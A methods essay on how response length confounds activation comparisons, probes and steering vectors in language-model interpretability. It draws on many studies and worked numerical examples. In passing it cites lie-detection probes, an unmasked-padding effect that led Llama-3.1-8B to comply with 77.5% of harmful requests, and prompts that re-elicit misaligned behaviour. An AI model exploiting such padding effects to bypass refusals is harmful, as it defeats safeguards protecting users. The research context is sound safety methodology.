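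One reason is that repeated filler adds tokens without adding much variety. Forty perpendicular vectors of equal size have a residual rank of 0.80. Adding 40 more perpendicular vectors of the same size raises it to 0.90, but adding 40 copies of one of the originals lowers it to about 0.70. Real token vectors are neither perpendicular nor identical, but the example suggests that "Note:" raised the honest prompts' residual rank less than varied text of the same length would have. The other reason is that the role-play prompts still differed from the honest ones in content. A fairer comparison would use a role-play of similar length that calls for the true answer.

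Padding can also create a new difference between conditions. Nyoma trained probes to detect lies in one family of models and tested them on another. After padding, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 still had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler also increased the distance between Phi-3's honest and deceptive activations to 0.35, compared with about 0.10 in the other models. Nyoma leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved because either prompt length or a reaction to the filler could explain it, and suggests measuring only the answer's tokens.

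### What filler does inside a model

Repeated tokens can produce unusual activations. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the cause in Llama-2. Such models give the first token of a text a very large vector, which draws a lot of attention in later layers. The first attention layer cannot distinguish a long run of one token from the start of a text, so the repeated tokens get very large vectors too. These vectors could dominate an average or a set of singular values. Some of the paper's experiments used hundreds of repetitions, far more than the padding in Nyoma's study, which averaged about 30 tokens in a multilingual version.

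The position of the filler also matters. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%, even though the filler contained no information about the problem. The model was using the extra positions to compute. When Brauer and colleagues copied the model's stored attention data at only the filler positions from one problem to another, the second problem's output often changed, and in 6% of cases the model gave the first problem's answer. Filler placed before the question didn't improve accuracy, because tokens can only use what comes before them. Padding between a question and its response would therefore give one condition extra computation on the question. Nyoma's padding came first, which avoided this problem.

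The choice of filler also changes how some models respond. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered about 91% of a set of multiplication problems correctly without filler. A filler of Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to nearly zero. With these lists, the model wrote long outputs instead of concise answers, so filler meant to equalise length can change the length of the output.

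Software adds special padding tokens so that it can process texts of different lengths in one batch, and normally hides them from the model with an attention mask. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) left these tokens unmasked to imitate a common programming error. Activations shifted strongly in Llama-2 and small Qwen models but little in Gemma models, and with 128 padding tokens Llama-3.1-8B complied with 77.5% of harmful requests. Even correctly masked padding can distort a result if researchers pool over it by mistake. If the padded positions count as zeros, padding a 100-token response to 400 tokens divides its mean score by four.

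### Cutting responses to equal length

Truncation avoids these side effects. If researchers keep only the first 100 tokens of every response, the activations for those tokens are unchanged, because a token's activations don't depend on later text. Every response then has the same number of tokens, at the same positions within the response, which removes the arithmetic effects of length on maxima, rank and path measures.

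It also discards whatever happens later. In the invented uncertainty probe example, brief responses averaged 100 tokens and a score of 0.30, and reflective ones 400 tokens and 0.60. Here are two ways in which the reflective score could have reached 0.60:

- The score rises by 0.0016 per token under both prompts but starts 0.06 higher under "reflect carefully". Over the first 100 tokens, the gap is 0.06.
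- The reflective score stays at 0.30 for 200 tokens and then jumps to 0.90. Over the first 100 tokens, the gap is zero.

In the second case the prompt has a large effect on uncertainty, but only after most brief answers have ended. Models often put qualifications at the end, as Han found when shortening training examples. Truncation also compares a complete brief answer with the opening quarter of a reflective one. If brief responses average 100 tokens, roughly half will be too short for a 100-token cutoff. Researchers then have to choose a lower cutoff or drop the short responses, which again selects responses by realised length.

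For maxima and rank, one can also draw the same number of tokens at random from each full response. This equalises the count without favouring the beginning, but later tokens still come after more text.

Activations can still carry information about response length when the number of tokens is matched. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) examined single reasoning steps from responses under 1,000 tokens and over 8,000. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. The features most active in steps from short responses clustered separately from those most active in steps from long ones, most clearly in the middle and late layers. Problem difficulty may explain some of this separation, since harder problems usually draw longer responses.

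### Having the model write the same text

If the model writes the same words under both prompts, the outputs match in length and content without cutting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this design to test whether Claude models could control their internal states. One prompt asked the model to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while copying a sentence, and the other asked it not to think about the word while copying the same sentence. The researchers measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence aligned with the direction associated with that word.

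The word's representation was stronger under "think" than under "don't think" in every model tested, and the gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers. Both prompts contained the word, so its presence could not explain the difference. Prompts that only mentioned the word, positively or negatively, such as "I often think about" and "I don't often think about", produced a much smaller gap or none.

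The design depends on the model copying the sentence exactly. In a replication on Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 50 words and 50 sentences, the model changed the sentence in 712 of 2,500 "think" outputs but only 4 of 2,500 "don't think" outputs. In the "think" failures, it usually added the word to the sentence. In the four "don't think" failures, the sentence already contained the word, and the model reworded the sentence without it. The analysis excluded every word-sentence pair that failed under either instruction, leaving 1,784 pairs.

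This exclusion selects on the output, which the instruction changed. The "think" instruction probably had its strongest effect in the combinations where the word appeared in the text, so the remaining ones are likely to understate it. The comparison is still fair because both averages cover the same combinations. The model always chose its most probable next token, so each combination had one fixed output under each instruction, and the researcher observed both. The 1,784 combinations that remained are exactly those where the two outputs were identical. If the researcher had dropped only the faulty outputs, the "think" average would have covered 1,788 combinations and the "don't think" average 2,496, and the gap would have mixed the effect of the instruction with differences between sentences.

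Researchers could keep all 2,500 combinations by supplying the sentence themselves and running it through the model after each prompt, as Nadaf did with responses written under a neutral prompt. The activations would then show how the model processes the sentence, even when it would have written something else.

Even when the text is identical, the model may have been about to write something different in each condition. In Gemma, the word's representation was strongest on tokens such as "the" and "of", after which the word could plausibly have come. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the model preparing to write the word and then not writing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* acknowledges a similar limitation, although its prompts told the model to write nothing except the sentence.

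The size of the effect also depended heavily on the measure. In Gemma, the shift towards the word's direction was small compared with the spread across unrelated words. For another measure, a second network translated each activation into a written description, and a language model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly the description referred to the word. These scores averaged 54.4 for "think", but only 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 for prompts that never mentioned the word.

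### Comparing a single shared word

Researchers can let the responses differ and compare activations only where the same word occurs. Dadfar had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either examine its own processing and report any "glints", or describe light glinting off a lake at sunrise. Last-layer activations on the token "glint" had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 within the self-examination texts and 0.97 within the lake descriptions, but only 0.53 between the two. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.)

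This avoids pooling, so the number of tokens in a response cannot affect the measurement directly. It does not control for the token's position or the text before it. The word also has different meanings in the two prompts, and different words are likely to follow it, which matters because the last layer's activations are used to predict the next token. Two uses of many ordinary words could therefore have a similarity of 0.53. Dadfar's follow-up is better evidence of something more general, because the direction between the two groups also separated 20 new introspective prompts from 20 others that did not contain the word.

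In another part of the study, Dadfar counted words such as "loop" in long self-examinations and correlated the counts with activation measures. Dadfar did not adjust for length, reasoning that it is "downstream of the introspective process". That is a good argument against treating length as a confounder, but longer texts contain more of every word whatever the model is doing. Dadfar checked for this with ten control words. "Loop" words had a correlation of 0.44 with one activation measure, and "pull", the prompt's own term for each step, had a correlation of 0.40. With 50 runs, those two figures are indistinguishable. However, the correlation for "loop" words vanished in texts about subjects such as roller coasters and knitting. Length alone would not explain this unless lengths varied much less in those texts.

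### Reading the last prompt token

At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction but generated nothing, so a difference in activations between conditions cannot come from actual output length. In most chat models, this token is part of the fixed formatting that opens the model's turn, so it is the same under both prompts. Researchers don't have to drop or cut any responses or choose a pooling rule.

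Activations read before the output starts can still predict a lot about the response. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* studied models fine-tuned on harmful advice under a system prompt that called them malicious. Without that prompt they seldom misbehaved, but some other prompts brought the behaviour back. For each prompt, the researchers measured how similar the activations at its last token were to the average from training. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned responses to a separate set of questions, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. The researchers note that the result is correlational, so the similarity may not cause the behaviour.

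Prompt length remains a possible confounder. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) left generated text out of their main analysis so that its length could not affect the results. They measured how closely the distances between all the prompt's token vectors resembled distances along a tree. Longer prompts supply more vectors, so they also compared prompts within each quarter of the length distribution, and the main differences between subject areas remained. Reading only the last token's vector removes the dependence on how many there are, but the token's position and the text before it still vary with the prompt. The instructions being compared should therefore have the same number of tokens where possible.

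Planned length also remains a confound when activations are read before the output starts. Dunefsky and colleagues found information about the intended length in activations at prompt tokens, so "be brief" and "reflect carefully" may differ at the last prompt token partly because they call for different amounts of text.

The main drawback of comparing activations at the last prompt token is that it only tests for differences present before the model starts responding. If a reflection prompt makes a model uncertain only after it has listed several objections, this comparison will show no difference. A null result therefore doesn't rule out a difference later in the response, and any difference found at that token may not last.

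Yang and colleagues show how to check whether a difference found in the prompt persists in the generated text. They had a general Qwen model and a version specialised for code respond to 50 programming problems, then ran each model again on the prompts and its own responses. The code model's value was 0.242 lower on the prompt tokens and 0.254 lower on the generated tokens, although its responses were longer, with a median of 208 tokens against 142. The similar gaps suggest that output length did not create the difference. The code model had the lower value for all 50 problems on the prompt tokens, but for only 45 on the generated tokens.

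## Length in probing studies

Researchers often compare two conditions by training a probe to tell them apart. If the probe classifies new responses correctly, they conclude that the activations represent the difference they built into the prompts. But if one prompt produces longer responses, the probe can succeed by using length. In the worked example, responses average 200 tokens under prompt A and 500 under prompt B, with a standard deviation of 100 in each. Labeling every response over 350 tokens as B would be right 93% of the time, and ranking responses by length would give an AUROC of 0.98.

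Training does not discourage a probe from using this rule. Suppose each activation vector is the sum of a starting vector, *u* if the prompt was B, *v* for every 100 tokens, and noise. If responses to B average 300 tokens longer, the difference between the conditions' average vectors is *u* + 3*v*. A difference-of-means probe uses that difference as its direction, so it can separate the conditions even if *u* is zero. Real activations do contain length information. *LARFT* (2026), a study of training models to follow length instructions, predicted the length of the final response from activations at the first and last generated tokens. The prediction worked only from about layer 10 upwards at the first token, but already worked in the early layers at the last.

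Testing a probe on held-out responses shows whether it has just memorised its training data, but not whether it relies on length, because those responses come from the same two prompts and have the same gap in length.

The table shows the results that several checks would give in the worked example for two extreme units: one whose activation equals the response's length, and one whose activation is 0 under A and 1 under B regardless of length.

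| Test | AUROC, length unit | AUROC, condition unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out responses | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Length regressed out of the unit | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Test set with balanced lengths | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Test set with A's and B's lengths swapped | 0.02 | 1.00 |

### A length-only baseline

The easiest check is to train and test a classifier on token count alone, using the same data splits as the probe. The check should include at least one flexible model, because the relationship between length and the label may be nonlinear.

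If the baseline matches the probe, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the activations contain any information about the label beyond length. A match doesn't prove that the probe uses length, because the condition unit in the table doesn't depend on length and scores only 0.02 higher than the length unit. If the probe does clearly better than the baseline, the activations contain some information about the label that length doesn't provide, but that information could be the topic or format of the text.

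Subtracting one AUROC from the other doesn't measure how much of the probe's success comes from length. It is better to compare a classifier that sees only length with one that sees length and the activations. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, made this comparison with position instead of length. They trained a probe on a model that calls software tools in sequence, to predict whether one call's output supplied an input to a later call. A classifier that saw only five numbers describing the calls' positions had an AUROC of 0.792. Adding the activations raised it to 0.869, a gain of 0.078 with a 95% interval of 0.032 to 0.127.

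With activations from an untrained copy of the model instead, the AUROC fell to 0.738. Thousands of uninformative inputs can make a classifier worse, so a small gain over the baseline may understate what the activations contain.

### Removing length from every dimension

Residualisation can also be applied to whole activation vectors before training the probe:

1. In the training data, regress each dimension of the activations on length.
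2. Subtract the predicted values from the training and test data, using the coefficients from the training data for both.
3. Train the probe on the residuals and test it on the held-out residuals.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used this procedure to control for prompt length. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted 444 programming tasks, and a probe used the 2,560 activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe had a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits. Removing prompt length from every dimension lowered it by 0.039, to 0.842. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657.

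Linear regression removes only straight-line dependence on length. For example, suppose condition A produces responses of 100 and 200 tokens, condition B produces responses of 300 and 400 tokens, and a unit's activation is 0 below 250 tokens and 1 above. Regressing the activation on length leaves residuals of 0.1 and −0.3 for A, and 0.3 and −0.1 for B. The B residual is higher in three of the four pairs of an A and a B response, so the AUROC is 0.75 even though the activation depends only on length.

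Curved traces of this kind can't explain Di Cicco's result, because a probe can't use them to predict the label better than the best possible classifier based on length. Di Cicco tried a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network on prompt length, and none scored above 0.657. The activations therefore contain something besides prompt length that predicts success. It may be task difficulty, since the tasks ranged from easy to hard and the study has no baseline for difficulty.

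Residualisation can also remove information about the concept itself. The condition unit in the table doesn't depend on length, but length predicts the condition, so the regression gives a slope of 0.23 per 100 tokens. Subtracting the fitted length effect shrinks the gap between conditions from 1 to 0.31 and adds variation within each condition, which lowers the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.83. A drop after residualisation, such as Di Cicco's 0.039, therefore doesn't measure how much the original probe relied on length. If a probe's performance falls to chance, either it relied on length or the concept was too closely tied to length for the regression to separate them.

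### Deleting a length direction

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, removed length in a different way. Their prompts showed a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and the prompts differed in how one source described its methods. A probe at the last prompt token learned to distinguish suitable methods from technical jargon that didn't fit the task. They trained the probe in one of three subject areas (venture capital, marketing and public health) and tested it in another.

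In OLMo 3.1 32B, the probe's mean AUROC in new areas was 0.92. However, the prompts with unsuitable methods were shorter in all three areas, and prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.81. Pradhan and Goley fitted a regression that predicted length from the activations, then removed each activation vector's component along the direction of the regression weights. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.79. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.81, because the length-only classifier was trained and tested within the same areas, which is easier.

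Deleting one direction can leave information about length in others. Suppose one unit equals length exactly and another equals length plus noise. The regression puts all its weight on the exact unit, so the deletion leaves the noisy unit unchanged, and a probe can still predict length from it. Di Cicco's method would have removed the linear effect of length from both units.

The venture capital prompts are better evidence that the probe detects more than length. Prompts with unsuitable methods averaged 379 tokens and those with suitable methods 384, and length alone did no better than chance (0.49). Probes trained on marketing and public health had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83 on these prompts before any deletion. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that the probe may track whether the statistical terms suit the kind of study described, a narrower property than the validity of the evidence.

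### Regression before or after splitting the data

Neuroscientists had already met these problems when they trained classifiers to decode information from brain images. *Family lexicon*, for example, examines how the brain represents familiar people and places. The researchers couldn't match the names for length, so they regressed name length out of the brain data separately for each split into training and test sets.

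The separate regressions matter because a single regression on the whole dataset can push accuracy below chance, as Snoek, Miletić and Scholte showed in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2018; published in *NeuroImage* in 2019). Suppose every A response has 100 tokens and every B response has 400. Regressing a unit on length across the whole dataset makes its average equal in A and B. If the data are then split in half and B's average is 0.2 higher than A's in the training half, it must be 0.2 lower in the test half. The probe therefore learns a rule that is backwards for the test data. With many units, these reversals add up. In a simulation of pure noise with 1,000 features and a confound identical to the label, accuracy fell to 0%.

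Snoek and colleagues found the same thing in brain scans of 217 people. They wanted to predict whether a scan came from a man or a woman without relying on brain size, which alone gave a score of about 0.8 (chance was 0.5). When they regressed out brain size using the whole dataset, many of their classifiers scored significantly below chance. When they fitted the regression only on the training data in each fold, as Di Cicco later did, scores were lower than without correction but still above chance.

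### When removing length adds information

*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes a different error, which fitting the regression within folds doesn't prevent. Subtracting a prediction based on length can put length information into a feature that had none. Suppose a unit is always 0 or 1 and the fitted slope is 0.0001 per token. After the subtraction, a 123-token response has a value of −0.0123 or 0.9877, and a 400-token response has −0.0400 or 0.9600. A classifier sensitive to small differences can now use the decimals to recover the length. In one of the paper's simulations, where the confound was the label itself, this effect raised a binary feature's AUROC from 0.52 to 1.00.

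Extreme values can cause leakage too. For example, A and B might each have ten responses, nine of which have a value of 0. The tenth is 10 in A and −10 in B, so the averages are 1 and −1. If length differs between the conditions but is constant within each, removing length subtracts these averages. A's nine ordinary responses move to −1 and B's move to 1. A cutoff at zero then classifies 18 of the 20 responses correctly, even though those 18 all had the same value before the correction.

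A linear probe such as logistic regression would give the unit in this example no weight, because the averages of A and B are now equal. Hamdan and colleagues found leakage with decision trees, random forests and neural networks but not with linear models, though they don't rule it out for linear models. Di Cicco's probe was linear, so leakage is unlikely to explain its 0.842. The risk would be greater for a nonlinear probe on sparse autoencoder features, because most of these are exactly zero at any given token and residualisation turns each zero into a number that depends only on length.

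The error can produce impressive results. Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 speech features to distinguish 126 people with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their random forest's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after they removed age, sex, education and depression scores, and to 0.91 when they removed only depression scores.

To find out why, they shuffled each feature across people, which destroyed any real link with ADHD, and then removed depression from the shuffled features. The AUROC was still 0.84, so most of the apparent signal came from the removal step. Researchers can run the same test on activations by shuffling each dimension across responses and then regressing out length. A score above chance reveals leakage, but a score at chance doesn't rule it out, because shuffling can also destroy the joint pattern of feature and confound that causes leakage.

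### Testing on balanced lengths

Another option is to give both classes the same length distribution in the test set, for instance by histogram matching. A probe that relies only on length will then score at chance. If the score stays high, length differences in the test set can't be the reason. It helps to keep the original probe, because retraining on balanced data tests instead whether the activations contain a usable signal apart from length. In the worked example, matching would leave only about 13 responses per condition, so an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about ten percentage points.

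Discarding responses to create the balance can inflate the score. Suppose eight responses differ in whether they are long or short and whether some internal feature is on or off, with two responses for each combination. Length and the feature both make hallucination more likely:

- Both long responses with the feature on contain hallucinations.
- Both short responses with the feature off are accurate.
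- In each of the other two pairs, one response contains a hallucination and the other is accurate.

The feature correctly classifies six of the eight responses, or 75%. Three of the four hallucinated responses are long and three of the four accurate ones are short, so balancing the lengths means dropping two long hallucinated responses and two short accurate ones. Both of the feature's mistakes are among the six responses in these two groups. If the researchers choose at random which two to drop from each group, the feature's average accuracy rises to 83%, although neither the feature nor the model has changed.

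Snoek and colleagues found this bias in their scans. They had to discard 40% to 46% of the participants to balance brain size, yet accuracy often rose. In a simulation they selected to show the effect clearly, accuracy rose from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier had been wrong on 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the retained ones. The increase was largest when the confound was only weakly related to the features, as in the example above.

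### Reversing the relationship with length

The most demanding check is to train the probe on data where condition B's responses are longer and test it on data where condition A's are longer. A probe that relies on length will then score below chance. An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that the probe uses another signal that outweighs any effect of length.

A result near 0.5 is ambiguous because the condition and length signals may cancel out. Researchers can separate the two effects if they are additive and the length gaps in the original and reversed data are equal and opposite. Suppose the probe's average score is higher for B than for A by 1.0 in the original data and by 0.2 in the reversed data. The condition then contributes (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and length contributes (1.0 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

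In Pradhan and Goley's data, descriptions of unsuitable methods had more technical terms per word than descriptions of suitable ones in venture capital and marketing, but fewer in public health. A classifier trained on the density of these terms in one area had a mean AUROC of only 0.33 in the others. The activation probe averaged 0.83 in Qwen 32B and 0.92 in OLMo, so it can't have relied on term density alone. The same test can't rule out that the probe relied on length, because the prompts with unsuitable methods were shorter in every area.

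Removing term density raised Qwen's mean AUROC from 0.83 to 0.93. Hamdan and colleagues would treat such a rise as a reason to check for leakage. But the probe was linear and density had pointed to the wrong class in several tests, so removing it more likely took away a misleading signal.

Researchers usually have to create a reversal themselves, as Alam did by writing prompts that produced long unfair responses and short fair ones. They can also vary length and the property of interest independently. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes sequences in which a target item appeared a set number of times among other items. Linear readouts recovered both the count and the total length, along nearly perpendicular directions. But when a readout of the count was fitted on sequences containing only the target item, where count and length are the same, it failed on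 the mixed sequences.

### What changes for output length

Di Cicco and Pradhan and Goley both controlled for prompt length, which is fixed before the model computes anything. Output length is harder to control for, even when the probe reads activations before the output starts.

At that point, as Merzouk and colleagues note of their length probe, the activations can reflect only the typical length of responses to a prompt. Regressing activations on realised length therefore removes too little of the length signal. Suppose a unit's activation equals the planned length, and planning and chance each account for half the variance in realised length. The fitted slope is 0.5, so subtracting the fitted values leaves half of the planned length in the activation. Averaging the lengths of several responses to the same prompt would give a better covariate.

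Planned length may have contributed to the code-correctness result. Di Cicco capped every attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the model would usually fail tasks that needed longer answers. The probe could have predicted some of these failures from how much the model was about to write, and removing prompt length would not prevent that. A baseline using the average length of uncapped responses to each task would show how much this matters.

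When a probe uses activations averaged over the response, regressing out length can equalise the conditions' means, but the averages for short responses are still noisier. A nonlinear probe can use this difference in spread to tell the conditions apart.

The prompt also affects output length, so length is a post-treatment variable and controlling for it can bias the comparison. For example, balancing lengths can leave harder questions in one condition than in the other, and a probe trained on the balanced responses could learn question difficulty instead of the prompting condition.

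### Length and hallucination detectors

Output length has proved to be a strong baseline for detecting hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared hallucination detectors on three sets of factual questions, using a language model to judge whether each answer was correct. The detectors were scores calculated from activations or output probabilities, not trained probes. The table gives the average AUROC for these detectors and for three measures based only on length.

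| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of several sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of those lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Effective rank of activations | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Eigenscore (consistency of activations across answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning across answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 |

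Semantic entropy did better than every length measure in both models. Effective rank and Eigenscore had little or no advantage over them, and both correlated strongly with length, at 0.76 to 0.89. These correlations don't prove that the detectors work only by tracking length, and Dahlem and colleagues later found that some attention-based features still detected hallucinations with length controlled.

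How researchers label answers can strengthen the link with length. Many earlier studies counted an answer as correct if it had a high enough ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Answers over 100 tokens consistently failed this test, whether or not they were true. On one set of questions, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.925 for Mistral with ROUGE labels, but only 0.678 when a language model judged the answers. A length-only baseline would reveal that ROUGE labels depend on length, but none of the corrections to the activations would fix them.

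Later work has extended the challenge to trained probes. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes when models generated their own answers. It also reports that labels based on simple rules can create a probe signal that transfers to other data.

The researchers therefore designed a task in which the answer's text would not help a classifier tell true answers from false ones. The model read a series of moves by an ant on a grid, followed by a proposed final position. The false positions were correct answers to other problems, so a classifier that saw only the proposed position scored 0.500. A probe scored 0.70 for short paths and 0.58 for paths too long for the model to track without writing out the steps. Because the researchers supplied the answers, the higher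 score could not have come from differences in how much the model wrote.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes at the last prompt token with the strongest of four baselines that used features of the question, such as its length, keywords and subject. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for whether the model would answer correctly beat the baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which was within the variation between folds. A probe for whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer beat the baseline by 7.4 points, and the same kind of probe did so by 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. Kazei also notes that choosing the best of 29 layers, but the best of only four baselines, tends to produce a small positive margin even when the activations add nothing.

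## Length in steering studies

Researchers can use the difference between two conditions' average activations as a steering vector as well as a probe. If the vector contains a length component, adding it during generation may change both the intended trait and the output length. Even a vector with no length component can change output length. Many ways of scoring a trait depend on length, so length matters when researchers measure the vector's effect as well as when they build it.

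### How a length gap enters the vector

As with a difference-of-means probe, a length gap between the examples with and without a trait carries over into the steering vector. If the trait adds *u* to an activation, every 100 tokens add *v*, and the examples with the trait are longer by an average of *g* hundred tokens, then

steering vector ≈ *u* + *g* × *v*

More examples reduce the noise but leave *g* × *v* unchanged. For example, in two dimensions, suppose *u* = (1, 0), *v* = (0.3, 0.4) and the gap is 300 tokens. The steering vector is then (1.9, 1.2), which points 32 degrees away from *u*. The table compares this vector with three corrections.

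| Method | Resulting vector | Cosine similarity with *u* |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | (1.9, 1.2) | 0.85 |
| Length-matched examples | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Subtracting 3 × *v* | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Projecting out the direction of *v* | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.80 |

Averaging activations differently does not remove the effect of length. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a long response counts no more than a short one. But if activations drift as a response goes on, the averages for long and short responses still differ.

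Computing the vector differently may not help either, because the difference in length is in the data. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar confound in vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures. When the failures are concentrated in one class, the vector captures a preference for one answer label. This happened both with principal component analysis and with differences in means. The paper's remedies include balancing the classes and projecting out the directions that produce the labels, and both have counterparts for length.

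### Length-matched examples

Matching works best when researchers write the examples themselves. For each of five personality traits, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and syntax. This avoids the selection problems that arise when researchers discard model responses to equalize output length.

Multiple-choice prompts are another way to equalise token counts. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tried to steer models to handle ambiguous questions about images by asking for clarification or answering for several possible subjects. It first compared full written answers, but these could differ in length and wording as well as in strategy. It therefore also listed both answers as options in one prompt and compared two versions that differed only in the final letter, A or B. The resulting vectors were more consistently effective,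 even though they were applied to free-form writing.

This design equalises sequence length but not option length. If the clarifying option is usually shorter, activations at the letter may still reflect the length of the chosen answer. Riedler and colleagues checked that the vectors did not simply separate A from B, but that check would not detect a difference in option length.

Matching on length can also create a new imbalance. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge text, has items in which the better answer is longer and items in which it is shorter. An earlier version equalised lengths by discarding items only from the first group. In that version, human annotators were unanimous on 16% of the items in one group and 54% in the other, so a judge that did better on items that divided the annotators would have looked biased towards length.

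If exact matching is impractical, researchers can average the vectors from two sets with opposite length gaps, as with probe scores. With gaps of 300 and −300 tokens, the vectors are *u* + 3*v* and *u* − 3*v*, which average to *u* if length has the same effect in both sets.

### Projecting out a length direction

Researchers can also project a length direction out of the steering vector, as Pradhan and Goley did with activations. In the example, the unit vector along *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The steering vector's component along it is 1.9 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 2.1, and subtracting 2.1 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.64, −0.48).

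Projection removes part of the concept whenever *u* and *v* are not perpendicular. Here *u* has a component of 0.6 along the length direction, which projection removes along with 3*v*. The result has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with *u*, compared with 0.85 for the uncorrected vector. Projection would bring the vector closer to *u* only if the length gap exceeded about 430 tokens. Subtracting 3*v* keeps the shared component, but it requires a good estimate of both the size and direction of *v*.

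Some concepts probably overlap with length. Merzouk and colleagues' estimate of the remaining tokens rose when a model wrote "Wait", so projecting length out of a doubt vector could remove some of the doubt. Researchers can't check this by measuring the angle between *u* and *v* because they don't observe *u* separately.

The length direction also depends on which examples are used to estimate it. If every long response shows the trait and every short one lacks it, subtracting the average activation of the short responses from that of the long ones gives the steering vector itself, and projecting this direction out of the steering vector leaves nothing. Estimating the direction only from responses that show the trait, or only from those that lack it, avoids this problem, though question difficulty may then influence the estimate.

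### Scores that change with length

Suppose an unsteered response has 100 tokens and two expressions of doubt, and a steered one has 250 tokens and four. The count has doubled, but the rate per 100 tokens has fallen from 2.0 to 1.6. Scoring only whether a response contains any doubt is also sensitive to length. If each token independently has a 0.5% chance of starting such an expression, 39% of 100-token responses will contain at least one, compared with 71% of 250-token responses.

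Rates per token are also biased by length. If a model always ends with one disclaimer, lengthening the response from 100 to 250 tokens cuts the rate from 1.0 to 0.4 per 100 tokens, although the model's behaviour has not changed. Averaging the rates of individual responses gives very short ones a lot of influence, since one expression in a five-token answer is a rate of 20 per 100 tokens.

Judges' ratings can also depend on length. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) tested whether giving a model a persona in the prompt made it fabricate more. Controlling for response length removed much of the difference in judged fabrication. The same could happen when a steering vector produces the persona.

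Output length also determines how much steering a response receives. If researchers add a vector at every generated token, a 400-token response gets four times as many additions as a 100-token one. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) found that accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed flat at every steering strength, because the model processed each question in a single pass and the vector was added only at the last position. Steering at all positions lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.36. A test with short answers can therefore understate the harm steering does to long ones.

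Researchers set the steering strength, but the steered model determines how long the output is, so length is again a post-treatment variable. The table lists what researchers can still compare.

| Comparison between strengths | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, with every response included | Total effect of steering | The score may rise with token count alone |
| Mean score under the same length instruction | Effect of steering under that instruction | Realised lengths may still differ |
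| Rate per 100 tokens | Total effect on how dense the trait is | Features that occur once per response become diluted |
| Score adjusted for realised length | Effect at equal length, if nothing unrecorded affects both length and score | Question difficulty often affects both |

Activations averaged over a steered response include the added steering vector, its effects on later processing, and the effects of any extra text. Running a fixed text through the steered model removes the effects of extra text.

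### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluators faced the problem of length in scoring before most steering researchers did. To control AlpacaEval's win rates for length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each model's comparisons with a fixed baseline model:

log-odds of winning = model term + *φ* × tanh(length gap ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction term

The tanh function levels off, so very large length gaps count for little more than large ones. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length gap to zero and recalculated the win rate. Because each model has its own *φ*, this is a separate-slopes analysis evaluated at the baseline's length.

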